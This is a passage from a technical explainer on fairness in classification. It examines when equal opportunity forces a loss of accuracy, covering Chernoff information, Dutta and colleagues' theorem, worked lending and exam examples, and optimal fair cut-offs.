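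They then raised the number of dimensions from 5 to 40. The estimates nearly matched the benchmark up to 20 dimensions and had small errors between 20 and 30. Beyond 30 they were clearly too high, which made the classes look more separable than they were.

The test does not isolate the effect of dimension. Each dimension was an independent clue to the class and added about 0.2 units of Chernoff information, so the true value rose from about 1 with 5 dimensions to about 8 with 40. With 30 dimensions it was about 6, so the best classifier would have misclassified at most one case in 800. The estimator may have failed because there were too many dimensions, or because the classes overlapped too little for 10,000 samples to contain many cases in the shared region. If the second explanation is right, the estimator could do better on data with many weak features and worse on data with a few very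 strong ones.

The estimates also provably converge to the true value as the sample grows, provided that the density-ratio estimator does too. The proof assumes that the ratio P1/P0 stays between two fixed positive limits. Normal distributions violate this assumption, because the ratio becomes arbitrarily large or small far from the centre, so the proof doesn't cover the cases in the tests. It also doesn't show how many samples are enough. In practice, the estimate also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. If the rate was too low, the estimate could settle on a wrong value, and if it was too high, the estimate became unstable. On real data, there is no known correct value to check the estimate against.

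In their experiments, the researchers kept the number of dimensions small, using six features from the census records and two numbers to summarise each image. Summarising can lose information, so the summaries may be less separable than the original images.

Berisha and colleagues had earlier found a way to estimate limits on the error rate itself without a neural network. The method pools the samples from both classes and connects them all with the shortest possible network of straight links between points. More links join a positive to a negative when the classes overlap heavily than when they are well separated. The number of these mixed links divided by the number of points estimates an upper limit on the lowest possible error rate, and a related formula gives a lower limit. With equal base rates, these limits are always at least as tight as the Bhattacharyya limits.

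An estimate of the density ratio can also be used to estimate error rates directly. Accepting everyone whose estimated ratio is above 1 approximates the group-optimal classifier at equal base rates, and counting its mistakes on fresh data gives estimates of its FNR, FPR and accuracy. A lender that has completed the first step of the neural estimator can therefore compare its groups by actual error rates instead of by the exponent, which bounds error only loosely and can misrank the groups.

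## The theorem that links unequal separability to a loss of accuracy

Dutta and colleagues published their main result on separability, Theorem 1, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. It shows that if two groups have the same Chernoff information, the group-optimal classifiers satisfy equal opportunity. If the values differ, these classifiers violate equal opportunity, and any pair that satisfies it is less accurate for at least one group than that group's best classifier. The theorem measures accuracy and fairness by error exponents, which affects how much it implies about real applicants.

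### The premises

As in the exam example, the college knows the true distributions of scores and may set a separate cut-off τ on each group's log-likelihood ratio. No other kind of classifier would do better, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The groups are the same size. Half of each group are positives, so the best cut-off is τ = 0 in both.

The theorem assumes that the classes overlap completely, meaning that every score that occurs among positives also occurs among negatives, and vice versa. Normal curves meet this condition because their tails never reach zero. The condition excludes perfect predictors, which would have infinite Chernoff information and lose no accuracy under equal opportunity anyway. The two classes must also differ somewhere, or the features would carry no information.

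The last premise defines how accuracy and fairness are measured. A group's accuracy is the smaller of its two exponents, E_FP and E_FN. A pair of classifiers is fair when both groups have the same E_FN, and its unfairness is the absolute difference between the two E_FN values. The theorem therefore requires equal bounds on the groups' FNRs, whereas equal opportunity requires the FNRs themselves to be equal.

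Dutta and colleagues add assumptions about where the data come from. They suppose that the recorded labels are correct, and that the conflict would disappear if the college could observe true ability. They call the data "unbiased" when the groups have equal Chernoff information. The proof uses none of this, so the theorem holds whatever made one group less separable, and we cannot use it to identify the cause. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, complain that researchers who blame noisier data about disadvantaged groups rarely give evidence for this explanation.

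### Moving one group's cut-off

The proof starts with a single group. Lemma 8 in the paper's appendix shows that moving the cut-off away from zero in either direction raises one exponent above C and lowers the other below it.

Suppose the college raises the cut-off to some positive τ. Then E_FP is the largest value of uτ − Λ0(u) for positive u, and E_FN is the largest value of uτ − Λ1(u) for negative u.

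1. Let u* be the point between 0 and 1 where Λ0 is lowest. Its height there is −C, so at u* the first expression equals u*τ + C. This is more than C, because u* and τ are both positive. The maximum is at least as large, so E_FP is above C.
2. Λ1 is the same curve moved one unit to the left, so its lowest height is also −C, and −Λ1(u) is never more than C. In the second expression u is negative, so uτ is negative and brings the total below C. E_FN is therefore below C.

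When τ is very high, the expression in step 2 does not reach a maximum at any negative u and only approaches 0 as u approaches 0. The exponent is then 0, which is still below C because C is positive.

If the college lowers the cut-off instead, the same argument applies with the two kinds of error swapped. The smaller exponent therefore equals C at τ = 0 and is below C at every other value of τ.

### From one group to two

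At τ = 0, both of a group's exponents equal its Chernoff information, C. The FNR exponent of each group-optimal classifier is therefore its group's C, and the classifiers are fair by the theorem's measure exactly when the two groups have the same C. In the exam example the values are 2 and 9/8, so the classifiers are unfair.

The loss of accuracy follows from Lemma 3. Suppose the college finds two cut-offs that give both groups the same FNR exponent. A group at its best cut-off has an FNR exponent equal to its own C. Since C is 2 for one group and 9/8 for the other, at least one group must be away from its best cut-off, and by Lemma 8 its accuracy exponent is then below its C.

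The argument works whenever each group has only one best cut-off and those cut-offs break the fairness rule. It uses Chernoff information only to test whether they break the rule. Dutta and colleagues remark that the same reasoning covers other criteria, such as demographic parity, and they acknowledge that earlier researchers had already shown that a trade-off exists. Nichani and colleagues, who restate the theorem as an impossibility result, point out that the analysis considered only whether the Chernoff difference is zero. A tiny difference therefore leads to the same conclusion as a huge one.

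The exponent can also fall without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the college has only a yes-or-no signal about each applicant, and the signal is right 80% of the time. The log-likelihood ratio is either 1.39 or −1.39, so cut-offs of −1, 0 and 1 all lead to the same decisions. The college accepts everyone with a favourable signal and wrongly rejects 20% of positives. Yet the FNR exponent is 1.01 at a cut-off of −1, 0.22 at 0 and 0 at 1. By the theorem's measure, the college loses accuracy when it moves the cut-off from 0 to −1 or 1, although no applicant's result changes.

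The theorem is more reliable when the college has many independent observations of each applicant, because the exponents then approach the true rates at which errors become rarer. With one exam, the FNR of the less separable group is about three times that of the other group. With four exams, the group-optimal FNRs are 0.135% and 0.003%, a ratio of about 43. More exams therefore make the groups more unequal by the theorem's measure, even though the usual measure, the gap between the FNRs, shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 0.13.

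### Which group moves

The theorem doesn't determine which group should lose accuracy. Dutta and colleagues analyse two remedies, and both are easy to calculate when scores are normally distributed. If the cut-off lies between a group's two averages, each exponent is half the squared distance from the cut-off to the relevant average, measured in standard deviations.

Lemma 4 concerns a college that makes the smallest of the four exponents as large as possible while keeping the FNR exponents equal. The less separable group's smaller exponent can never exceed 9/8, so neither can the smallest of the four. It reaches 9/8 only if that group stays at its best cut-off, an exam score of 2.5. The more separable group must then have an FNR exponent of 9/8 too. Raising its cut-off from 2 lowers its FNR exponent continuously from 2 towards 0, so the exponent equals 9/8 at exactly one cut-off. That cut-off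 is also 2.5, and only the more separable group loses accuracy by using it.

Under Lemma 5, the college protects the more separable group by leaving its cut-off at 2. It lowers the other group's cut-off until that group's FNR exponent rises from 9/8 to 2, at an exam score of 2 (τ = −3/2). This reduces the group's FPR exponent from 9/8 to 1/2. Its accuracy exponent is the smaller of the two, so that also falls to 1/2. Dutta and colleagues write this remedy as a maximisation, although the fairness condition alone determines the cut-off.

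The table compares both remedies with the cut-off of 2.32, which gives the fewest errors among the fair options.

| Exam cut-off | FNR exponent | FPR exponent, more separable group | FPR exponent, less separable group | Worst exponent | Errors among 20,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-optimal: 2 and 2.5 | 2 and 1.125 | 2 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 896 |
| 2.5 for both (Lemma 4) | 1.125 | 3.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1,033 |
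| 2.32 for both | 1.41 | 2.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 983 |
| 2 for both (Lemma 5) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,135 |

The worst exponent is the same in the first two rows. Equal opportunity does not reduce the quantity that the college maximises in Lemma 4, because the less separable group sets the limit with or without it. The loss appears only in the more separable group's own exponent, which falls from 2 to 1.125. This exponent also makes the two groups look equally accurate, when their real accuracies are 96.3% and 93.3%, because taking the smaller exponent ignores the very low FPR that the higher cut-off gives the more separable group.

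Lemma 5 needs a condition that is missing from its premises. Its proof assumes that the slope of Λ1 takes every value from minus infinity to infinity, so that the college can reach any FNR exponent by lowering the cut-off far enough. This is true of normal scores but false when the likelihood ratio has a lowest possible value. With the 80% signal, lowering the cut-off raises the FNR exponent to 1.61 at most. Lowering it further makes the college accept everyone, and the exponent jumps to infinity. If the other group's Chernoff information is 2, no cut-off produces a matching exponent. The paper's Theorem 2, about hypothetical data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate, relies on Lemma 5 and so needs the same condition, but Theorem 1 and Lemma 4 do not.

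### Why Lemma 4 does not minimise total error

Total error is the sum of all four error rates, while Lemma 4 concerns only the worst exponent. Suppose the college lowers a common cut-off slightly from 2.5. To keep the FNRs equal, it must admit the same number of extra positives from each group, say one. The likelihood ratio at the cut-off determines how many negatives come with them. In the less separable group the ratio is 1, so one extra positive brings one extra negative. In the more separable group the ratio is about 7.4, so one extra positive brings only 0.14 of a negative. Total error falls, because the college corrects two mistakes and makes 1.14 new ones.

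The college should keep lowering the cut-off until two extra positives bring two extra negatives. This happens at about 2.32, where 1.72 of the extra negatives are in the less separable group and 0.28 are in the other. At 2, the cut-off in Lemma 5, two extra positives would bring about 5.5 extra negatives, so that cut-off is much too low. Lemma 4 rules out even a small move below 2.5, because it would reduce the less separable group's FPR exponent, which is already one of the lowest.

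*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) gives a general solution for minimising total error and works it out mainly for demographic parity, with an extension to equal opportunity. The best fair classifier is again a cut-off for each group, and how far each cut-off moves from the group's own optimum depends on the group's size. Lemma 4 assumes equal group sizes and moves only one group's cut-off.

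The two answers converge as the college gathers more exams per applicant. With four exams, the common cut-off on the average score that gives the fewest errors is 2.44, and with many more it approaches 2.5. The largest error rate is then much larger than the others, so controlling it is nearly the same as controlling the total.

### Unequal base rates

An appendix to the paper covers groups in which positives and negatives are not equally common. If π is the base rate, Dutta and colleagues redefine a group's accuracy exponent as the smaller of

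E_FP − log 2(1 − π) and E_FN − log 2π

The adjustment gives less weight to errors in the rarer class, since they contribute less to the total. By Lemma 9, the group-optimal cut-off, τ = log[(1 − π)/π], also maximises the adjusted exponent. The adjusted exponent is therefore still useful for choosing a cut-off within one group, unless positives are extremely rare. In the less separable exam group, once the base rate is below about 1.1%, every cut-off above the optimal one has the same adjusted exponent, even those that reject almost everyone.

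The appendix does not restate Theorem 1 for unequal base rates, and the theorem as stated would not hold for them. Suppose two groups both have the score distributions of the less separable exam group, and therefore a Chernoff information of 9/8. If half of one group are positives but only 20% of the other, the second group's best cut-off rises from 2.5 to about 2.96, and its FNR exponent is 0.54 instead of 1.125. The group-optimal classifiers are then unfair despite equal Chernoff information. They can also be fair when Chernoff information is unequal, because a low base rate can reduce the more separable group's FNR exponent to the other group's level.

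Lemma 3's reasoning still works as long as each group has one best cut-off. If the group-optimal classifiers have different FNR exponents, equalizing the exponents must reduce accuracy for at least one group. But the college must now calculate those exponents at each group's own cut-off, because Chernoff information alone no longer determines them. Nichani and colleagues use the same adjusted exponents to extend the Chernoff difference, and they acknowledge that the base rates skew the result.

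For groups that also differ in size, the appendix gives a modified version of the objective in Lemma 4, with a weight for each group and class. The printed formula subtracts the weights, but it should subtract their logarithms. Dutta and colleagues suggest solving the modified objective by plotting the curves and reading off the tangents, as before. They do not prove which group would then have to move.

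## When the loss is unavoidable and when it is not

Theorem 1 compares bounds on error rates. For the actual error rates, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity without losing accuracy if and only if the most accurate classifiers for each group can all have the same false negative rate.

### The exact condition

Suppose the bank may use a separate rule for each group. Its overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size, and the rule for one group doesn't affect accuracy in another. Overall accuracy is therefore highest only when each group's rule is as accurate as possible. If rules this accurate can have the same FNR in every group, the bank can satisfy equal opportunity without losing accuracy. Otherwise, it has to use a less accurate rule for at least one group, which lowers overall accuracy. Group sizes affect how large this loss is, but not whether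 it occurs.

Several rules can tie for the highest accuracy in a group. These rules all approve applicants who will probably repay and refuse those who will probably default, but they can differ on applicants whose chance of repaying is exactly 50%. Approving all of these applicants gives the lowest FNR, refusing them all gives the highest, and approving a random share of them can give any FNR in between. Each group therefore has a range of FNRs that are possible at maximum accuracy, and equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy when the groups' ranges overlap.

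With continuous scores, almost nobody is at exactly 50%, so each range shrinks to a single number. In the exam example, these numbers are 2.3% and 6.7%. Because they differ, the college can't satisfy equal opportunity without losing accuracy.

Ties, where approving and refusing an applicant are equally accurate, matter when records are coarse. In the earlier example of missing records, group A's FNR is 10%. Half of group B's applicants have no signal and exactly a 50% chance of repaying, so group B's FNR can be anything from 0.05% to 50.05%, depending on how many of them the bank refuses. If the bank refuses about 20% of them by lottery, both groups have an FNR of 10%, and their accuracies stay at 90% and 75%. Equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy here, although the groups differ in both accuracy and Chernoff information.

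A bank can check the condition without knowing who repaid, as long as it knows each applicant's chance of repaying. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a group's true-positive rate equals

(average of approval probability × chance of repaying) / (average chance of repaying)

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of information, known as soft labels, to estimate the best attainable trade-off.

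Pinzón and colleagues also plot every possible classifier by its error rate (horizontally) and the difference between the groups' true-positive rates (vertically). If there are finitely many combinations of features, the points fill a convex polygon. Fair classifiers lie on the horizontal line at zero, and the most accurate ones are at the polygon's leftmost corner, or along its left edge if there are ties. Equal opportunity doesn't lower the maximum accuracy when that corner or edge touches the line.

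### Testing the Chernoff account with yes/no signals

Suppose the bank has only one yes-or-no signal about each applicant, such as a flag on a credit file, and half of each group would repay. The table shows two versions of this problem. The last two columns are for the most accurate rule.

| | Positives with the signal | Negatives with the signal | Chernoff information | Accuracy | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
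| Equal separability, group A | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 75% | 40% |
| Equal separability, group B | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 75% | 10% |
| Unequal separability, group A | 80% | 10% | 0.35 | 85% | 20% |
| Unequal separability, group B | 80% | 30% | 0.15 | 75% | 20% |

**A loss despite equal separability.** The signal suggests repayment in group A and default in group B. Group B's figures are group A's with positives and negatives swapped, so the two groups have the same Chernoff information. The bank is most accurate when it approves people with the signal in group A and people without it in group B. Most of its mistakes are then refusals of good applicants in group A and loans to people who default in group B. The false negative rate is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. There are no applicants for whom approval and refusal are equally accurate, so equalizing these rates, as equal opportunity requires,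 must reduce accuracy.

The remedy that loses the least accuracy is to raise group B's FNR to 40%. The bank approves a random two-thirds of group B's applicants without the signal, and group B's accuracy falls from 75% to about 66.7%. Lowering group A's FNR to 10% would be worse, because the bank would have to approve three-quarters of group A's applicants without the signal, and accuracy in that group would fall to about 56%.

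Both remedies need a lottery. Without one, the bank could match the FNRs only by approving or refusing everyone, and either way it would be right half the time. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues point out in *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints* that equal opportunity typically requires some randomness. They argue that randomness is sometimes the only fair way to allocate something indivisible, and give the US Diversity Visa and Beijing's car licence plates as examples.

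Theorem 1 does not reveal this conflict because the exponent for the FNR is 0.17 in both groups. That exponent guarantees only that each FNR is at most 84%, so one group's FNR can be 40% while the other's is 10%.

Unequal separability does not always cause a loss. When the signal appears for 80% of positives in both groups, the bank should approve everyone who has it. Both FNRs are then 20%, and the groups differ only in their FPRs. The loss is zero even though the Chernoff difference is 0.20. Nichani and colleagues read Theorem 1 as an impossibility result, but this example shows that their reading is correct only for exponents, not for error rates.

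The bank's best rule and its FNR would stay the same if the signal appeared for any share of group B's negatives below 80%. Group B's separability could therefore range from almost nothing to very high without creating a conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity. But if the signal appeared for 79% of the positives in one group, the two groups' FNRs would differ by a percentage point.

The result depends on the cost of each mistake. If a default cost four times as much as a missed good loan, the bank would lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. The signal implies a chance of 89% in group A but 73% in group B, so the bank would refuse everyone in group B. The FNRs would be 20% in group A and 100% in group B.

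Sharma and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the best classifier must be fair at every cost ratio. They require the probability of being a positive to have the same distribution in both groups, among positives and among negatives. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the groups must have the same base rate and the same distance between the average scores of positives and negatives, measured in standard deviations. Groups this similar are probably rare, so a bank that finds that equal opportunity causes no loss at one cost ratio should expect a loss if the ratio changes.

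### When Chernoff information gives the right answer

The Chernoff account is exact if the base rates are equal and, within each group, positives and negatives have normal scores with the same spread. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, the FNR is Φ(−d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Since C = d²/8, this becomes

FNR = Φ(−√(2C))

The FNR falls as C rises, so two groups have the same FNR exactly when they have the same C. In the exam example, C is 2 for one group and 1.125 for the other, and the formula gives FNRs of Φ(−2) = 2.3% and Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%.

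Comparing Chernoff information also works when both groups have yes-or-no signals that are equally reliable for positives and negatives, because C again determines the FNR. But the formula relating C to the FNR is different. At C = 0.5, the FNR is 15.9% for normal scores and 10.2% for a yes-or-no signal of this kind. The comparison can therefore give the wrong answer if one group has normal scores and the other has a yes-or-no signal.

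The account also fails when positives and negatives have unequal spread. Suppose the positives in one group average 3 points more than the negatives, with a standard deviation of 2 points for positives and 1 for negatives. At equal base rates, the best classifier has an FNR of 21.4% and an FPR of 7.8%. Suppose a second group has the same two curves with the labels swapped. Its Chernoff information is the same, but its best classifier has an FNR of 7.8%, so equalizing the two groups' FNRs lowers accuracy. The loss in the yes-or-no example therefore doesn't depend on the data being coarse.

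The successful cases all have symmetry between the two kinds of error. If each group's best classifier has equal FNR and FPR, both rates equal the group's error rate. The bank can then test for a conflict by comparing the groups' best accuracies, without using Chernoff information.

### Separating base rates from separability

Different base rates can make equal opportunity conflict with accuracy even when both groups have the same Chernoff information, and the gap in error rates can be large. If the scores of positives and negatives in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and averages 2 standard deviations apart, C is 0.5 in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the most accurate thresholds then give FNRs of about 16% and 38%.

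For normal scores with equal spread, a single formula covers both influences:

FNR = Φ(−d/2 + log[(1 − π)/π] / d)

The first term depends only on separability. The second contains the base rate π, and disappears when π is 50%. It is divided by d, so base rates matter most when the features are weak:

| Distance between averages | FNR at a base rate of 50% | FNR at a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
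| 1 standard deviation | 30.9% | 81.2% |
| 2 standard deviations | 15.9% | 37.9% |
| 3 standard deviations | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 4 standard deviations | 2.3% | 4.9% |

How much of an observed FNR gap is due to separability and how much to base rates depends on which base rate we hold fixed. Suppose the more separable exam group has a base rate of 50% and the less separable one has a base rate of 20%. Their FNRs are 2.3% and 15.0%, a gap of 12.7 percentage points. If both groups had a base rate of 50%, the gap would be 4.4 points, which leaves 8.3 points due to base rates. If both had a base rate of 20%, the gap would be 10.1 points, which leaves only 2.6. Both splits are valid, so a report of either one should include the base rate held fixed.

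A difference in base rate can also cancel a difference in how far apart the positives and negatives are. A group with averages 3 standard deviations apart and a base rate of about 18% has a false negative rate of 15.9% at its most accurate threshold, the same as a group with averages 2 standard deviations apart and a base rate of 50%. Equal opportunity then doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the best achievable accuracy is 95% for the first group and 84% for the second.

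If a bank maximises balanced accuracy, base rates do not affect its cut-off, which is a likelihood ratio of 1 in every group. Any remaining conflict comes from the shapes and overlap of the distributions, and Theorem 1 covers only this part of the problem.

In the most extreme case, the features don't help tell positives from negatives within either group. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* includes a family of examples in which everyone in one group has a chance of being positive just below 50%, and everyone in the other just above it. The most accurate rule refuses the whole first group and approves the whole second group, so the FNRs are 100% and 0%. If everyone's chance is 49% in the first group and 51% in the second, the entire gap in FNRs comes from a difference of 2 percentage points in the base rates. Approving everyone removes the gap and lowers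 accuracy only from 51% to 50% when the groups are the same size.

### When no fair classifier beats a constant guess

Equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy when the features fully determine the label in both groups. If they do so only in group A, that group has only one most accurate rule, and its FNR is zero. The bank then avoids a loss only if its most accurate rule for group B also refuses no good applicants.

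Equal opportunity need not reduce accuracy even when prediction is imperfect. If nobody in either group is more likely to default than to repay, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone, which also satisfies equal opportunity. Using the features then can't improve accuracy, even if they help distinguish safer applicants from riskier ones.

At the other extreme, equal opportunity can remove all the accuracy gained from using features. Pinzón and colleagues compare fair classifiers with the better of two constant guesses, approving everyone or refusing everyone. The table shows their smallest example, which has one yes-or-no feature, scaled to 800 applicants.

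| Group | Feature | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 300 | 45% | 135 | 165 |
| A | Yes | 100 | 75% | 75 | 25 |
| B | No | 200 | 75% | 150 | 50 |
| B | Yes | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 |

Approving everyone gives the correct decision for 520 of the 800 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses the 300 applicants in group A who lack the feature and approves everyone else. It gives the correct decision for 550, or 68.75%. But it refuses 135 of group A's 210 good applicants and none of group B's, so the false negative rate is 64% for group A and 0% for group B.

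No fair rule does better than 65%, the accuracy the bank gets by approving everyone. If it then raises both FNRs by 1 percentage point, it refuses 2.1 good applicants and about 2.57 bad ones in group A, a gain of 0.47 correct decisions. In group B, it must refuse 3.1 good applicants. Even if it chooses people without the feature, it refuses only about 1.03 bad ones with them, a loss of 2.07 correct decisions. The net loss is 1.6 for every percentage point, and it grows once the bank has refused all the riskiest applicants. The best fair rule is therefore to approve everyone, which keeps group B's accuracy at 77.5% but lowers group A's from 60% to 52.5%.

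Pinzón and colleagues prove that for essentially any set of two or more feature values, some distribution of applicants makes a constant guess the best fair rule. They also wrote an algorithm that generates such distributions at random. In one of its outputs, 77% of the population belongs to a group whose members each have an 89% chance of being positive. The best classifier for that population is about 86.5% accurate, and the best fair one is about 80.6% accurate. These results don't show that such populations are common.

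If each group contains some people with a chance of repaying above 50% and some with a chance below 50%, a fair classifier can always beat a constant guess. If refusing everyone is the better constant guess, the bank can instead approve a small random share of the likely repayers in each group, choosing the shares so that the true-positive rates match. Each approval is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy rises. If approving everyone is the better guess, the bank can instead refuse a small share of the likely defaulters in each group.

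If a group has a base rate of 50% and its features carry any information, some members must have a chance of a positive outcome above 50% and others below it, because the average is 50%. The features therefore can't lose all their value under the 50% base rates that Dutta and colleagues assume. In the example with 800 applicants, the base rates are 52.5% and 77.5%, and nobody in group B is more likely to default than to repay.

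The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity*, give a full characterisation of when a fair classifier can beat a constant guess. An exact test also follows from the counting argument above. Suppose approving everyone is the better guess, and let m be the lowest chance of repaying in a group. For each good applicant whom the bank refuses at that level, it also refuses (1 − m)/m bad ones, a net gain of 1/m − 2 correct decisions. A fair bank must refuse good applicants from each group in proportion to how many the group has. It can therefore beat the guess exactly when

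sum over groups of (group's share of all good applicants) / m > 2

In the example, the sum is (210/520)/0.45 + (310/520)/0.75, or about 1.69. This is not above 2, so the bank can't satisfy equal opportunity and still be more accurate than it would be by accepting everyone. If refusing everyone is more accurate than accepting everyone, the test uses the highest chance in each group instead of the lowest, and the sum must be below 2.

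Group size affects the result of the test. If group B had only 40 applicants, with the same proportions, the sum would be about 2.11 and a fair rule could be more accurate than approving everyone. However, the most accurate fair rule would refuse 64% of group B's good applicants to match group A's FNR, and group B's accuracy would fall from 77.5% to about 43%. Overall accuracy would be 58.5%, compared with 54.8% for approving everyone. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy and equal FNRs would choose this rule, although it levels down a small group whose members mostly repay.

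A milder version of the problem has come up in practice with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel, cited in the conference paper by Pinzón and colleagues, found that forcing the false-positive rates to be both equal and low would make decisions about Black defendants almost random.

### Classifiers that may not use group membership

If the bank may not use group membership and must apply one rule to everyone, its most accurate rule is to approve an applicant when people with the same features, taken from both groups together, have a more than 50% chance of repaying. The bank can no longer choose the two FNRs separately, because any common rule sets both. It can therefore satisfy equal opportunity without losing accuracy only if one of the most accurate common rules has the same FNR in both groups, and overlapping ranges of FNRs don't guarantee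 this.

The table compares the average accuracy of the best rules for groups of equal size.

| | Uses group | Uses group, fair | Ignores group | Ignores group, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no signal, equal separability | 75% | 70.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes/no signal, unequal separability | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Normal scores, base rates of 50% and 20% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Exam example | 95.5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
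| Exam, less separable group marked 1 point lower | 95.5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 93.0% |

In the first four rows, equal opportunity causes no further loss of accuracy once the bank or college is banned from using group membership. In the exam example, the best common cut-off is 2.32, which was already the most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity even when group membership could be used. The ban causes the whole loss, and equal opportunity adds none because positives have the same scores in both groups. The same is true of the example with different base rates.

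The first row shows a more extreme case. The signal suggests repayment in one group and default in the other, so it is useless to a bank that can't take group membership into account, and accuracy falls to 50%. A fair rule that uses group membership reaches 70.8%, so here the ban on using it lowers accuracy far more than equal opportunity does.

In the last row, the college can no longer use a separate cut-off to correct for the lower marks. The best common cut-off is about 1.68, which rejects 9.4% of positives in the less separable group and 1.0% in the other. Only accepting everyone or no one would equalise these rates, because any other common cut-off rejects a larger share of positives from the group with lower scores.

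A more complicated rule can equalise the two groups' FNRs, but perversely, it rejects the applicants with the highest scores. The most accurate fair rule that uses only the score accepts applicants between about 1.46 and 5.54 and rejects everyone else. Very high scorers are nearly all positives from the more separable group, so rejecting them raises that group's FNR without the college asking who belongs to it. More than nine in ten of the positives the college rejects from that group scored above 5.54. Both FNRs become 6.7%, and errors among 20,000 applicants rise from 983 to about 1,395.

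## How much accuracy is lost

When the groups' most accurate rules have different false negative rates (FNRs), equal opportunity must reduce accuracy. The loss may be only three more errors per 20,000 decisions, or it may be all the accuracy gained by using the features. The size of the loss depends on the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity, and a short formula gives that rule's cut-offs.

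### The best fair cut-offs

Let p be an applicant's chance of being a positive, given their features and their group. Approving the applicant instead of refusing them adds 2p − 1 correct decisions on average, so without a fairness constraint the bank approves whenever p is above 1/2.

Call the group with the lower FNR group 1 and the other group 0. Let n1 be the share of the whole population who are positives from group 1, and n0 the share who are positives from group 0. To bring the groups together, the bank can put a price m on the difference between their true-positive rates. Mathematicians call m a Lagrange multiplier. Approving someone from group 1 now has a cost, because it widens the difference, and approving someone from group 0 has an extra benefit:

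group 1: 2p − 1 − m p/n1

group 0: 2p − 1 + m p/n0

The bank approves whenever the value is above zero, so the cut-offs on p are

group 1: 1/(2 − m/n1)

group 0: 1/(2 + m/n0)

At m = 0, both cut-offs are 1/2. As m rises, the bank becomes stricter with group 1 and more lenient with group 0, and the difference between the FNRs shrinks. If no two applicants have the same chance, the difference shrinks smoothly, and some m makes it zero. At that m, no other fair rule is more accurate than the bank's. The bank's rule maximizes accuracy minus m times the difference, and this value equals accuracy for every fair rule because the difference is zero.

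In the exam example, the groups are the same size and half of each are positives, so n0 and n1 are both 0.25. The FNRs are equal when m is about 0.18. The cut-offs are then 1/(2 − 0.72), or 78%, for the more separable group and 1/(2 + 0.72), or 37%, for the less separable group. Each is that group's chance of being a positive at an exam score of 2.32, the common cut-off that gave the fewest errors earlier.

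The smaller group's cut-off moves further. If one applicant in ten belongs to the less separable group, n0 is 0.05 and n1 is 0.45. Both cut-offs start at 50%. The more separable group's rises to 58%, and the less separable group's falls to 22%.

Hardt and colleagues showed that the best fair rule can be built from these chances, but gave no explicit cut-offs. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived cut-offs of this form for a bank that trades accuracy against fairness at a fixed rate. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, proved the formula for exact equality. They assumed that chances vary continuously and that each group includes some people with at least a 50% chance of being positives. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* extended the result to a bank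 that tolerates a small difference in FNR. Such a bank uses the smallest m that brings the difference within its tolerance.

Equal opportunity multiplies each group's usual cut-off by a factor, whereas demographic parity adds or subtracts an amount. The difference arises because every approval counts equally towards a group's approval rate, but an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying contributes more to the true-positive rate than one with a 40% chance. Equal opportunity still multiplies the cut-off when the two kinds of error have different costs. A bank that normally lends above an 82% chance of repayment would multiply 0.82 by one factor for group 0 and another for group 1.

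Menon and Williamson show that if the bank may not use group membership, the cut-off depends on each applicant's features. It is higher for people whose features, among positives, are typical of group 1. This explains why the rule rejected everyone who scored above 5.54 in the exam example where the less separable group had lower marks. In that example, m is about 0.33, which is more than n1, so the college rejects even near-certain positives if their scores make them likely members of the more separable group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these individual cut-offs to several protected attributes at once.

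### Finding the cut-offs from data

A real bank has to estimate p and m. Chzhen and colleagues first train an ordinary model on past applicants whose outcomes are known, then search for the m that makes the estimated true-positive rates equal. The search needs only features and group membership, because the model supplies each person's chance of being a positive. A bank could therefore set its cut-offs using recent applicants whose loans have not yet come due. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the remaining FNR gap shrinks to zero and accuracy approaches the best possible as both sets of data grow, provided the model's estimates become accurate.

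*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) describes two other ways to reach the same cut-offs. The bank can change the proportions of positives and negatives from each group in the training data, or it can train the model with different penalties for errors in each group. With unlimited data, all these methods give the same classifier. Adjusting the cut-offs after training takes the least computation, since the bank trains the model only once.

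### The last part of the gap costs the most

In the exam example, the multiplier m is also the rate at which accuracy rises as the college allows a larger gap. Its value is 0.18 when no gap is allowed, so allowing a gap of 1 percentage point would raise accuracy by about 0.18 points. The rate falls as the gap grows. Without any constraint, the gap is 4.4 points. Closing the first half of it adds about 23 errors among 20,000 applicants, and closing the second half adds another 64.

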